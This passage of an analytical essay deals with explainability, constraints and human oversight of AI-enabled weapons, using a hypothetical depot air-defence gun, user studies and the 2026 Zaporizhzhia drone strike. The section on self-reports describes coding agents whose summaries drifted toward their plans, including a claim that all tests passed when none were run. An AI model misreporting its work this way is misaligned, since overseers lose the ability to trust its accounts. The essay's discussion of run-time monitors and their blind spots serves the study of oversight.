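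Pictures may also be harder to doubt than text. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a paper on tutoring, cites earlier research in which misleading visual cues persuaded people more than errors in text did, and a wrong picture with wrong text was doubly misleading. When picture and text conflicted, people were more likely to question the AI.

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this and not that?" One way to produce it is to search for the smallest change to the input that would change the label. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to software that detects cyberattacks on drone networks. The screen showed the old and new values of each measurement that would have to change. The search allowed only values that occur in real data, and the screen displayed a message when no valid change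 existed.

At the depot, the line might read "would be 'helicopter' if the object were twice as long". This suits an operator who is deciding between those two labels and can compare the length with a radar reading. But several changes might flip the label, and the screen shows only one. The method also works best on measurements that people understand. If the classifier works directly on pixels, the smallest change that flips the label may be a scatter of dots that no one can interpret.

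Plain-language explanations usually come from a language model. In the chat version of Nguyen and colleagues' tool, the model matched the user's question to one of several explanation methods, ran that method and summarised the result. The explanation was therefore based on a calculation, although the summary could still distort it. In other systems, the same language model gives both the answer and the reasons, and nothing ensures that those reasons match how it produced the answer.

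### Faithful and persuasive explanations

An explanation is faithful if the features it names really drove the output, and persuasive if it makes people accept the output. Researchers can measure the first without asking any user. Nguyen and colleagues ranked the features by their stated importance, replaced the top *k* with values drawn from the training data, and measured how far the system's probability for its original label fell:

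Δₖ = *p*(original input) − average *p*(input with the top *k* features replaced)

They then averaged Δₖ over *k* = 1 to 5. Testers at the depot could apply the same idea by greying out the rotors whenever the explanation is "because of the rotors". The score for "drone" should then drop by more than it does when they grey out another patch of the same size. If the score stays at 99%, the explanation is wrong.

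Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on simple classifiers whose important features they already knew, and it found more than 90% of those features. This is good evidence that the method can work, but a large image network is a harder case, and nobody has a list of the features it actually uses to compare with LIME's results. Neither test covers the sentence that a language model writes afterwards.

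To catch an error, the operator needs an explanation that makes a wrong label look wrong. If the display says the system labelled an object a drone because of the cloud behind it, and that explanation is faithful, the strange reason is good cause to hold fire. A display that gave a plausible reason for every label would remove that warning. A ministry that chose its display by asking operators which explanations they found most convincing could easily choose the more dangerous display.

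### Experiments on catching errors

Most recent experiments find that generated explanations make people agree more but help them little or not at all to reject errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from a language model, GPT-5.1, that was right 75% of the time. Half the participants saw the model's written explanation. In a second, independent split, half saw one verdict based on the photos and another based on the technical details, in addition to the combined verdict. The table shows both splits of the same 240 people. The values of d′, which measures how well people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, are again approximate.

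| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% | 0.3 |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% | 0.3 |
| Combined verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% | 0.3 |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 35.8% | 0.3 |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points, but only because people agreed more often with advice that was usually right. The small fall in rejections was not statistically significant, though the fall was significant with separate verdicts.

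Seeing the separate verdicts changed participants' decisions only when the two verdicts agreed. Participants treated agreement as proof, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. A depot screen with the lines "camera: drone" and "radar: drone" could have the same effect. Agreement between two independent sensors is often real evidence, unlike in this experiment, but testers should measure how strong that evidence is before the screen displays the agreement. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for reliability.

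Nguyen and colleagues' experiment came closer to military work. Fifty-seven people with some experience of AI reviewed 20 alerts about possible attacks on a drone network. The software had judged 14 of the alerts correctly and six incorrectly. One group saw only the software's verdict, another also had a dashboard of explanations, and a third could question the chat tool. Accuracy was 62% with the verdict alone, 74% with the dashboard and 71% with the chat.

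Despite these gains, participants who saw explanations were more likely to abandon a correct judgment when the software was wrong. In these cases, those without explanations kept their correct answer 57% of the time on average, compared with 29% for those using the dashboard and 11% for those using the chat. Chat users scored barely higher overall than the 70% they would have got by accepting every verdict. The groups were small, but the drop was large, and it occurred among people who knew something about AI and were reviewing events after the fact.

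Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, a study led by the US Army Research Laboratory, varied how persuasive the explanations were. They had 320 people predict someone's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o supplied a prediction, either alone or with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive style did not raise agreement further, but it slowed people down. Timing began only once the whole text was on the screen, so the actual delay was longer than the one measured.

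Older research supports this. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved performance and adding explanations did not improve it further. But there are exceptions. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, the explanations quoted parts of the source documents and described how they supported the AI's verdict. People who saw these explanations did not follow wrong advice more often than people who saw none. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also gave people source documents with the AI's verdict. Its 208 participants followed correct advice 73% of the time and incorrect advice 36% of the time. All but three opened at least one document, and participants rated the evidence more useful than anything else on the screen.

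*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a plausible reason for the mixed results. It reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive texts but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations added little to what people could already see for themselves. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also found that how much explanations helped people catch errors varied by task. In one of its studies, an explanation raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

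For the depot, this is another reason to prefer lines the operator can check independently, such as the one about the flight list. The designer would still have to test them on users. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that almost nobody who publishes an explanation method does this.

### Reports that a system writes about its own work

Some systems also write an account of a whole task afterwards. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined such reports in September 2026. The study covered 5,851 sessions in which AI agents wrote and edited software for real developers, and did not concern weapons. For each session, the researchers compared the agent's plan, its final report and a log of its actions that ordinary software had recorded.

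On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions in the log. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. A language model given only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log. A report has to omit some actions to be shorter than the log. But the reports were about equally incomplete whether or not the agent had kept to its plan, so missing actions were not a sign that it had departed from the plan.

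When an agent had followed its plan, its report tended to match the log. The further it had departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. One report included the claim "All tests pass", although the log showed that the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. The study gives no reliable rate for such false claims, because its automatic method of checking them agreed poorly with human judgement.

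Coding agents and weapons do very different work, so the 9% figure doesn't carry over, but the risk of drifting towards the plan might. Suppose a language model summarised the depot gun's night as "tracked three objects, engaged one drone", when the gun had lost one of them for twenty seconds. That gap would matter to anyone investigating a crash. The depot's staff should therefore treat the log as the record and use the summary only to find entries in it.

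### Explanations in combat

An explanation is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Wood points out that nobody reads explanations while a weapon operates without human oversight, as the drones near Bakhmut reportedly did. He also doesn't think reviewing them beforehand would solve this, because the light, angle and temperature at which the weapon will encounter each object are unknown. The list of possible explanations would therefore be either too long to use or incomplete.

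Time limits how much explanation an operator at the screen can use. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a 60-word explanation takes 15 of the depot's forty seconds, before the operator has checked anything. The software also needs time, because LIME runs the network again on every altered copy. In 2016, one explanation of an Inception label took around ten minutes. Current hardware is far faster, but the display would still have to deliver explanations early enough to be useful, and for several objects at once during a raid. Puscas warns that explanation tools can add to the workload in intense operations.

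Wood argues that a shortened explanation is likely to omit the subtle factors behind a particular decision, while one detailed enough to reveal a fault may require a computer scientist's training to understand. Puscas likewise found that most visual explanation tools make sense mainly to machine learning specialists. Users can also interpret the same explanation differently, and it may reinforce a mistaken idea they already hold. A depot crew would need practice with the gun's faulty explanations as well as its good ones, because a crew that has seen only sensible reasons will tend to accept any reason as a justification.

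Puscas also raises the question of blame, since the operator might be held entirely responsible for an error if the weapon were fully explainable. Suppose the log shows that "label depends partly on cloud" appeared twelve seconds before the gun fired on the helicopter. An investigator could conclude that the operator ignored a warning, even if three other objects were on the screen and the line used a term that nobody had taught the crew. The explanation could then do more to protect the developer from blame than to protect the helicopter. To guard against this, the depot should record everything else that was competing for the operator's attention and how long each line was visible.

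### Whether a commander needs reasons at all

Many people consider it unacceptable to use a weapon whose actions nobody can explain. *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) quotes Liz O'Sullivan, who resigned from a technology company over its military work. If someone asks why an autonomous weapon killed a person, O'Sullivan wrote, "the complete lack of an answer simply will not do".

Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, makes a legal case for such explanations. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep the expected harm to civilians in proportion to the military advantage. Explanations would not make a weapon better at either task, she writes, but they would show testers which cues it relies on and the limits of its ability. Commanders could check that it had taken the right factors into account.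 Anyone who then delegated a task to the weapon would know how it worked, and could more fairly be held responsible for the result.

The best support for this side comes from a text experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. A classifier that sorted messages about atheism from messages about Christianity was 94% accurate in testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. On a fresh set of web pages, its accuracy was 57%. A second version, from which the researchers had removed many of these misleading features, scored lower in testing (89%) but higher on the web pages (69%). Anyone who chose between the two by test accuracy would have picked the wrong one. The depot gun could likewise rely on cloud without its trial record revealing it.

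Wood accepts that explanations help in such cases, but argues that the people they help are designers and fault investigators. The person who uses the weapon needs to predict when it will work, and can learn this without knowing why. He compares an opaque weapon to a military dog, whose handler can't read its mind but, after years of training with it, knows when it is about to misbehave. An animal psychologist might explain the dog's motives better than the handler but predict its next move less well. Wood also fears that explainability will become a "check box", and that an army will give a weapon to people who barely know it because the screen displays reasons. In his view, the crew of the Vincennes failed because people and machine worked badly together, and an explainable Aegis would not have fixed that.

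The point about prediction is strong, and the experiments above support Wood's doubts about explanations during use. But the comparison with dogs has limits. A software update can make a handler's experience out of date overnight, which doesn't happen with a dog. A handler can also see a dog hesitate, whereas the depot gun may label a courier drone "drone 99%" with no outward sign that anything is unusual. Wood's answer would be to give each system dedicated handlers who train with it from the start, but this would be hard to arrange for a weapon that an army buys in thousands.

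The comparison with human subordinates supports both sides. Kovite, a legal adviser at the American Red Cross, describes experiments in which people confidently gave false reasons for their choices. Those who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a detergent, but said they liked the box or that their mother used it. When experimenters secretly swapped the photo of the face a person had preferred, people noticed only a quarter of the time and otherwise readily justified a choice they had not made. Commanders have always relied on soldiers whose stated reasons may be wrong, so it seems unfair to demand true reasons from a machine.

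Kovite concludes instead that machines with accurate explanations could be easier to correct than people. But a language model that writes a plausible reason after the event has much the same fault as the people in those experiments. There are also reasons to hold the machine to a higher standard than a soldier. A commander shares a great deal of common sense with a soldier, can question them and can hold them responsible. A flaw in a network is also present in every copy, unlike one soldier's odd habit.

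In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (July 2026), Wood and Rebera take the argument against relying on explanations further, holding that commanders should by default not use an opaque system. Because tiredness and overload deplete judgement, they would have a commander consider such a system only when doing without it would exhaust the judgement needed for other critical decisions. Even then, the commander should first look for a more predictable system or a subordinate with time to spare. They argue that character, experience and honesty about one's own limits guide this choice, and that no rulebook or explanation can replace them.

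This advice about restraint is sensible, but it only partly fits the depot. The commander may need the gun because drones arrive faster than even a rested crew can react. A nearly exhausted commander would also struggle to judge whether the exception applies, so it would be safer to decide before the raid.

Wood and Rebera concede that setting limits on an opaque weapon requires at least a minimal understanding of how it functions, what mistakes it might make and how serious they would be. They write that a commander without that understanding should not use the weapon, and that explainability can help a commander choose the limits. Salmanowitz expects much of the benefit to come from testing in simulation, before anyone delegates a task to the weapon.

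The two sides therefore disagree less about preparation than about the moment of attack. Before the gun is used, somebody has to investigate what its labels depend on, because it can have a good record and still label targets for bad reasons. An engineer with several weeks and a faithfulness test can do this, as long as the findings reach the commander in a usable form. During the forty seconds, a generated reason is more likely to lead the operator to agree with the gun than to expose a mistake. If the engineer reports that the label "drone" depends partly on cloud, the commander can forbid automatic fire on cloudy nights, and the operator never has to read an explanation of it.

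## Setting limits on where, when and against what the weapon may act

A constraint is a limit that people set on where, when, against what or how often the weapon may act, such as a ban on automatic fire on cloudy nights. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, mentions the familiar limits on target type, duration and area, as well as limits on the number of engagements (separate attacks) that a weapon may carry out by itself. The ICRC's (2026) proposals go further and would confine the weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

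Limits on a weapon do little good if the weapon can loosen them itself. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) therefore urged states to keep a clause under which only a human can change the weapon's target and mission parameters. The group adopted its final report three days later. At a later meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained that important paragraphs had been removed at the last minute. The drafts are therefore better evidence of what negotiators discussed than of what states accepted.

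At the depot, one night's limits might look like this:

| Limit | On the depot screen | What the check relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Northern sector, without the corner that the road crosses | Map and direction of aim |
| Duration | 22:00 to 05:00 | Clock |
| Number | At most six engagements | Counter |
| Target type | Attack drones only | Classifier |
| Conditions for holding fire | Visibility below 2 km, or a listed flight within 5 km | Visibility sensor, flight list and radar |

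### From the screen to the gun

When the commander cuts the corner out of the sector, the interface turns the new line into coordinates and sends them to the gun to store. Each step can go wrong even if nobody changes the learned system. If the gun's clock runs on universal time and the depot is three hours ahead, "22:00 to 05:00" becomes 01:00 to 08:00 local time. The depot is then undefended for the first three hours, and the gun is still live when the morning helicopters arrive. The screen should therefore show the limits stored in the gun, converted back to local time and drawn on the map, rather than what the commander typed.

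The word "sector" is also ambiguous. A sector could limit where the target is, where the barrel points or where a missed round may land. A target drone can be well inside the permitted area with the road directly behind it, where a missed round could land. A commander who closes a corner of the map to protect drivers probably wants to keep missed rounds out of it, and the interface can show this risk by shading the ground those rounds could reach.

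### Building a limit into training

Developers can make a control policy learn a limit. Ordinary reinforcement learning only makes high-scoring actions more likely. Constrained training keeps a second tally, called the cost, which goes up whenever the program does something forbidden. It then looks for the program that earns the most reward while keeping the average cost below a limit:

maximise E[Σ *r*ₜ] subject to E[Σ *c*ₜ] ≤ *d*

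Here *r*ₜ is the reward at time step *t*, *c*ₜ is the cost at that step, E is the average over many simulated nights, and *d* is the limit. Suppose the simulator adds 1 to the cost whenever the gun fires with the road behind its target, and the developer sets *d* at 0.01. The gun may then do this at most once in 100 simulated nights on average.

A common way to solve the problem is to maximise the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is a weight adjusted during training. Training raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. If a guaranteed hit earns 10 points and firing across the road adds 1 to the cost, firing still gives a net gain when λ is 4, but not once λ passes 10.

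The limit applies only to the average over all simulated nights. If it snowed on 1% of those nights, a gun that fired across the road once on every snowy night, and never on any other, would meet the limit exactly. In a snowy January, it would break the rule night after night. Setting *d* to zero only partly solves this, because training still covers only the nights the simulator produced. The developer also sets the limit months before the mission, so constrained training suits permanent rules but can't help a commander who wants to close a corner of the sector at nine in the evening.

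### Giving the limit to the trained policy

Developers can let the commander change a limit on the weapon, such as the sector it may fire in, on the night of an operation by making that limit one of the policy's inputs, alongside the camera image. During training, they vary the sector at random and penalise the policy for firing outside it, so that the policy learns to act differently in different sectors. When the commander sets a new boundary, the policy receives it as a few numbers.

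A policy that receives the limit as an input can plan around it. For example, it can turn the camera towards a drone that is about to enter the permitted area instead of following one that is leaving. But nothing forces the network to keep the weapon within the limit, because the limit is just another input. If the training sectors were all between 60 and 180 degrees wide, a commander who sets a 15-degree sector causes distribution shift by giving the network an input outside its training range.

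### Checking each action from outside

A run-time monitor is a separate, simpler program that checks the learned system's actions during use and blocks those that break a constraint. When the learned system issues a command to fire the gun, the monitor lets it through only if the line of fire is within the permitted sector, the time is within the permitted hours and the number of engagements so far is below the cap.

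A programmer can write such checks in very little code, and a colleague can read them. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program this small lets no forbidden command through. The proof holds whatever the network does, even after retraining, but it assumes that the measurements are right and that no command can reach the trigger by another route.

A monitor also needs a safe action to fall back on. The gun can hold fire, which protects the helicopter but leaves the fuel exposed. A weapon in flight cannot stop instantly. Suppose a drone approaches the edge of its permitted area at 30 metres a second, the monitor takes half a second to react, and the drone can slow by 5 metres a second every second. The drone covers 15 metres before it starts to brake and another 90 while braking (30² ÷ (2 × 5)), so the monitor must step in at least 105 metres before the edge. If the position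 reading may be wrong by 20 metres, the margin becomes 125. The commander's screen should show this inner line as well as the edge of the permitted area, because the monitor will step in there.

| Where the limit acts | When the commander can change it | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| In training | Only by having the system retrained | An average over simulated conditions, if training succeeded |
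| As an input to the policy | Before the mission, or during it if there is a link | Nothing beyond what tests have shown |
| In a run-time monitor | Before the mission, or during it if there is a link | Every action, if the measurements and the fallback are sound |

The monitor gives by far the strongest guarantee, but a gun that relied on it alone could keep tracking drones it was not allowed to shoot while a permitted one got past. It makes sense to give the sector to both the policy, which can use it to plan, and the monitor, which enforces it. The screen can show the operator how often the monitor has blocked a command. A sudden rise would indicate that the policy is not responding to its limits as it did in testing.

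Some proposals blur the difference between a limit and a preference. *Synthesized Command & Control*, an opinion piece by Elise Annett and James Giordano in Breaking Defense, would put the commander's intent into the software beforehand as a mixture of constraints and weightings. They have good reason to want this done in advance, since by the time a machine asks a person to approve a strike, its earlier choices about positions and priorities may have left that person with few options. But a target worth ten points will outweigh a five-point penalty for firing near a road, while it will not override a constraint enforced by a monitor. A commander who reads "avoid the road" on a screen therefore has to know whether it is a constraint or a weighting. Annett and Giordano report no tests of their scheme.

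### Limits that pass through the classifier

A monitor can check place, time and number without the learned system, provided the navigation and the clock are sound, but it usually has to take the target type from the classifier. If drones are permitted targets and the classifier labels a helicopter "drone", the monitor lets the gun fire even though helicopters are not permitted targets.

Engineers can use other instruments for part of the job. A monitor could block fire at anything that radar shows to be longer than four metres, or at anything broadcasting a civil aviation code. These rules are crude. They would not protect the courier drone carrying blood supplies if it had no transponder, and an enemy could copy the code. But an error inside the network cannot disable them, and they can be explained to the commander in a sentence. Next to "attack drones only", the screen should show which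 part of that limit an independent sensor checks and which part depends on the network's label.

A correct label can also lead to an unlawful attack. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers, then goes back to carrying civilians before the strike. A classifier would correctly label it a bus both times. Tanks, warships, missiles and military radars are military objectives by nature, and the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to such objects. Earlier UN drafts included this kind of restriction, but the July 2026 draft did not.

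The restriction would reduce mistakes about what an object is being used for, which no camera can reliably show, but it would not stop a classifier from mistaking a tractor for a tank.

### How area and time multiply mistakes

A commander who cannot rule out such mistakes can at least reduce the number of civilian objects the weapon meets. Take a weapon that searches an area for military vehicles. There are 20 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and the weapon has a 0.5% chance of mistaking each one for a target. If the mistakes are independent of each other, the chance of at least one is:

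1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of civilian vehicles. Ten square kilometres contain 200 vehicles, which gives a 63% chance of at least one mistake. One square kilometre contains 20, and the chance is about 10%.

The 0.5% is itself an estimate. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 600 trials with civilian vehicles and no mistakes to support it. After only 150 clean trials, the true rate could be as high as 2%, and the commander's choice looks very different:

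| Area searched | Civilian vehicles | Chance of a mistake at 0.5% | Chance of a mistake at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | 20 | 10% | 33% |
| 5 km² | 100 | 39% | 87% |
| 10 km² | 200 | 63% | 98% |

Mistakes are independent if a mistake about one vehicle does not make a mistake about the next more likely. A learned system's mistakes are often not independent, because one cause, such as low sun or fresh snow, can affect every picture on the same day. Suppose the weapon makes no mistakes on nine days out of ten, and on the tenth it mistakes 5% of civilian vehicles for targets. The average error rate is still 0.5%. Over ten square kilometres, the chance of at least one mistake falls from 63% to 10%, but on the bad day the weapon selects about ten civilian vehicles as targets instead of one.

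In that case, shrinking the area to one square kilometre lowers the chance of at least one mistake only from 10% to about 6%. Its main effect is to reduce the damage under poor conditions from ten vehicles to one. The screen should therefore show the expected number of mistakes under those conditions as well as the overall chance of one.

Operating for longer raises the chance of a mistake just as covering a larger area does, so a small area with no time limit can be as dangerous as a large one. If traffic replaces all 20 vehicles every hour, a weapon that watches a single square kilometre for ten hours will encounter 200 vehicles, and the chance of a mistake is again 63%.

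A cap on engagements limits how many mistakes the weapon can act on, but does not change its chance of mistaking any given vehicle. On the bad day, a cap of one turns ten wrong attacks into one. It may also prevent the first wrong attack, depending on what else is in the area. Suppose the ten square kilometres contain five real targets, the weapon would recognise all five, and it comes across everything in random order. With independent mistakes and a cap of one, the chance of attacking a civilian vehicle drops from 63% to about 15%, because the weapon will usually have used its one attack on a real target. If the area contains no real targets, the chance stays at 63%, because the weapon keeps searching until it labels something a target or runs out of time. A commander whose intelligence is a day old may believe the area contains real targets when it contains none.

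An interface could do this arithmetic as the commander drags the boundary. A display next to the map would show the estimated number of civilian vehicles inside, the source and age of that estimate, and the expected number of mistakes. The vehicle estimate, too, should come from a source other than the weapon's own labels. It should also vary with location, since a square kilometre around a market usually has far more traffic than a square kilometre of forest.

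### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a small drone that looks like a model aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets (a 19-year-old student), Oleksii Svirin (41) and Roman Karpii (48), according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Three days earlier, Zakharchenko's *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) had reported AI-equipped Molniyas over the city.

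In the fullest account, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, the New York Times reporter Andrew Kramer (2026) writes that operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once close, it was to choose its exact target itself, most likely the propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. Ukrainian officials said the onboard computer was not encrypted. Investigators found terrain images on it, which let the drone follow landmarks, and code that showed the kinds of object it had been trained to attack. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

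The drone never reached the tanks. It failed to get round a building near the station, hit a wall and blew up.

Ukrainian investigators have a reasonable case, set out in Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), that nobody was steering the drones. The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting by radio. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules inside the drones. These small commercial computers can run image recognition on board. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Kramer it would be the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with such a system. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts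 "believe" something similar.

That caution is justified because the evidence comes from one side in the war. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Meduza points out that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product, but that does not establish what the software on it did that day.

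The accounts also differ on what the operators chose. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that they programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks. In Kramer's version, they chose the station, and the choice of tanks probably came from the drone's training. If Kramer is right, the operators set the location, but the developers had already set the target type. It is unclear whether the drone had recognised any tank before it hit the wall. The deaths may have resulted from a navigation failure unrelated to the choice of target.

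Judged by the usual list, these limits were tight. They allowed for one petrol station, probably one type of object, and one explosion, since the drone destroys itself when it attacks. Three people still died, because limits on what a weapon may attack do not control where it explodes if it fails on the way. Castellanos-Jankiewicz observes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", but defining the category better would not have saved the people beside that wall. Only limiting the route, or not sending such a weapon into a city, could have saved them.

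Perfect recognition would not have made the attack acceptable either. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. The ICRC's rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature would have excluded the pumps and tanks, but an interface can enforce that rule only if the commander is willing to set it.

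Satellite navigation is easy to jam, so a drone may work out its position by matching its camera picture to stored images of the ground. If a learned system does the matching, enforcing the limit on area also depends on a black box, and a monitor that uses the same position estimate can make the same error. A commander needs to know how the weapon will find its position when jamming starts, and how inaccurate that estimate has been in tests.

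Kramer reports an opposing argument, that weapons with AI are safer than unguided bombs and shells because they can make a decision before they strike. This has some force, since a shell has no limit on target type. But the people who fire a shell choose where it should land, and they don't rely on it to distinguish a tank from a tractor.

### Orders made of goals

Boxes on a map cannot express an order such as "guard the depot until the convoy has left, then stop, and call me if the flight list fails to arrive". Don Brutzman and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School have developed mission orders for robots that a person can read and software can carry out. A mission in their approach consists of goals. Each goal can end in success, in failure or in an exception, such as a broken constraint, and the order specifies what comes next in each case. An invented order for the depot gun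 might begin:

| Goal | After success | After failure | After an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Receive tonight's flight list | Go to 2 | Hold fire, call the operator | Hold fire, call the operator |
| 2. Find an attack drone in the sector | Go to 3 | Repeat until 05:00, then stop | Hold fire, call the operator |
| 3. Fire, at most six times in the night | Return to 2 | Return to 2 | Hold fire, call the operator |

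Before the mission, ordinary software can check that such an order specifies what follows each outcome and that no path reaches goal 3 without passing through goal 1. An order with ten goals has only 30 outcomes, so an officer could also check them on paper.

The check covers the logic of the order but not the accuracy of the information it relies on. Goal 2 succeeds whenever the classifier produces the label "attack drone", so the mission moves on to goal 3 even if the label is wrong. The structured order does show the commander exactly where the mission depends on the black box, so the commander can add a condition there, such as confirmation from a second sensor or a call to the operator.

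### Deciding in advance

A commander has more time to write a good order before a raid than during it. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, uses this idea to propose "advance control directives", modelled on the advance care directives in which patients set down what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. People cannot decide well in real time when a weapon acts too fast, when many act at once, or when one acts so slowly that its supervisors stop paying attention. Devitt suggests that they deliberate beforehand and record the result in an explicit contract that investigators can examine after an incident.

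Before writing and signing a directive, people would have to work with the system in development, simulation, exercises and trials. Devitt would use simulation to slow down a fast system so that people can consider each decision, and to speed up a slow one so that they see its important moments close together. At the depot, the commander could replay last month's raid at a tenth of its real speed, stop at each object, and record what the gun should have done.

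The medical comparison is helpful on timing but weaker elsewhere. A patient's directive concerns their own body, whereas a commander's puts other people at risk. A doctor also interprets the patient's wishes and can see when the situation is not what the patient had in mind. The depot gun would follow the commander's directive even on a night when it did not fit the circumstances. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough for such contracts to meet ethical and legal concerns, and doesn't set out specific legal requirements or operational limits. A directive for a black box should at least carry an expiry date and a list of the conditions it assumes, so that it goes back to the commander when those conditions change, such as when the software is updated or the first snow falls.

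### Commanding by intent

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) for moving further from detailed control. They say the popular standard of "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They prefer to start from mission command, the approach many Western armies use with human subordinates. The commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the result to achieve, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Setting rules and constraints is one of the functions of mission command, along with stating the intent, assigning roles and monitoring progress.

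Mission command describes fairly well what commanders of autonomous weapons do, since they set terms and do not choose each shot. But it also rests on mutual trust and shared understanding. A lieutenant ordered to "keep the depot safe" knows without being told that shooting down an ambulance helicopter would defeat the order's purpose. Hepworth and colleagues accept that not all the principles of mission command carry over to machines. When they ask whether a machine can meet each principle, they answer "Yes and No" for several.

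Orders that state an intent have the same problem as limits on target type, but to a greater degree. A monitor that can check "do not fire south of the road" cannot check "keep the depot safe", so the learned system has to interpret that order as well as act on it. The more an order leaves to the machine, the less of it anyone can enforce from outside. Stating an intent is a useful way to guide a black-box system within firm limits, but a poor substitute for those limits.

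### Showing what the system took an order to mean

Language models let a commander type or speak an order and have software turn it into settings. Suppose the order is "Guard the tanks tonight, but leave the hospital flights alone." The software has to determine when "tonight" ends, whether the tanks are fuel tanks or armoured vehicles, and whether a courier drone with blood on board counts as a hospital flight. An officer who knew the depot would settle all this without having to think about it. A good language model will usually get it right too, but the danger is that it will occasionally get something wrong and nobody will notice.

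Armies deal with this between people by having subordinates repeat an order in their own words. A paraphrase from the language model is a weaker check, because a fluent sentence can sit on top of wrong settings. It is safer for ordinary software to display the settings directly, on the map and the clock, next to the words they came from:

| Words in the order | Setting | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
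| "Guard the tanks" | Northern sector, around the fuel tanks | Monitor, from the map |
| "tonight" | 22:00 to 05:00 local time | Monitor, from the clock |
| "leave the hospital flights alone" | Hold fire on any object that matches the flight list | Monitor, from the list and radar |
| The same words | Courier drones: not on the list, and the classifier has no label for them | Nothing |

The last row is the most valuable because it shows the commander that part of the order has no effect, while there is still time to ring the hospital and get the courier flights onto the list. Once the commander confirms the settings, the monitor enforces them, and the original sentence is not used again. If the sentence instead went straight into a policy that takes language as an input, the guarantee that the weapon would follow it would be as weak as for any other input, and the commander would have no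 settings to inspect.

After 50 correct translations, people stop reading confirmation screens. The interface can make errors easier to notice by highlighting what has changed since the previous night's order, and by prompting the operator to clarify an ambiguous phrase instead of selecting the most likely meaning without notice.

Settings that match the order can also have effects the commander did not foresee. Staff can find some of these by applying the new order to recordings from earlier nights and showing the commander moments when it would have changed what the gun did. One clip might show the gun holding fire on a scout drone because the drone flew close enough to a listed helicopter to match the flight list. The commander could then tighten the matching rule, or accept letting an occasional scout drone through to keep the helicopter safe.

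## Watching, intervening and stopping the weapon

If the gun labels a helicopter a drone and the helicopter is missing from the flight list, the limits a commander sets in advance will not protect it. Somebody has to override the gun, which means stopping, vetoing or replacing its action. Until now the depot's operator has had forty seconds to do this, but might have only ten if an object flies in low behind trees.

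### A ten-second budget

For a veto to work, the gun's warning has to reach the screen. The operator then has to notice it, understand it, decide what to do and press a button, and the command has to travel back to the gun. With invented times, the steps might add up like this:

| Step | Operator watching this object | Operator busy with another object |
|---|---|---|
| Warning reaches the screen | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
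| Operator notices it | 1 s | 4 s |
| Operator understands it | 3 s | 5 s |
| Operator decides | 2 s | 2 s |
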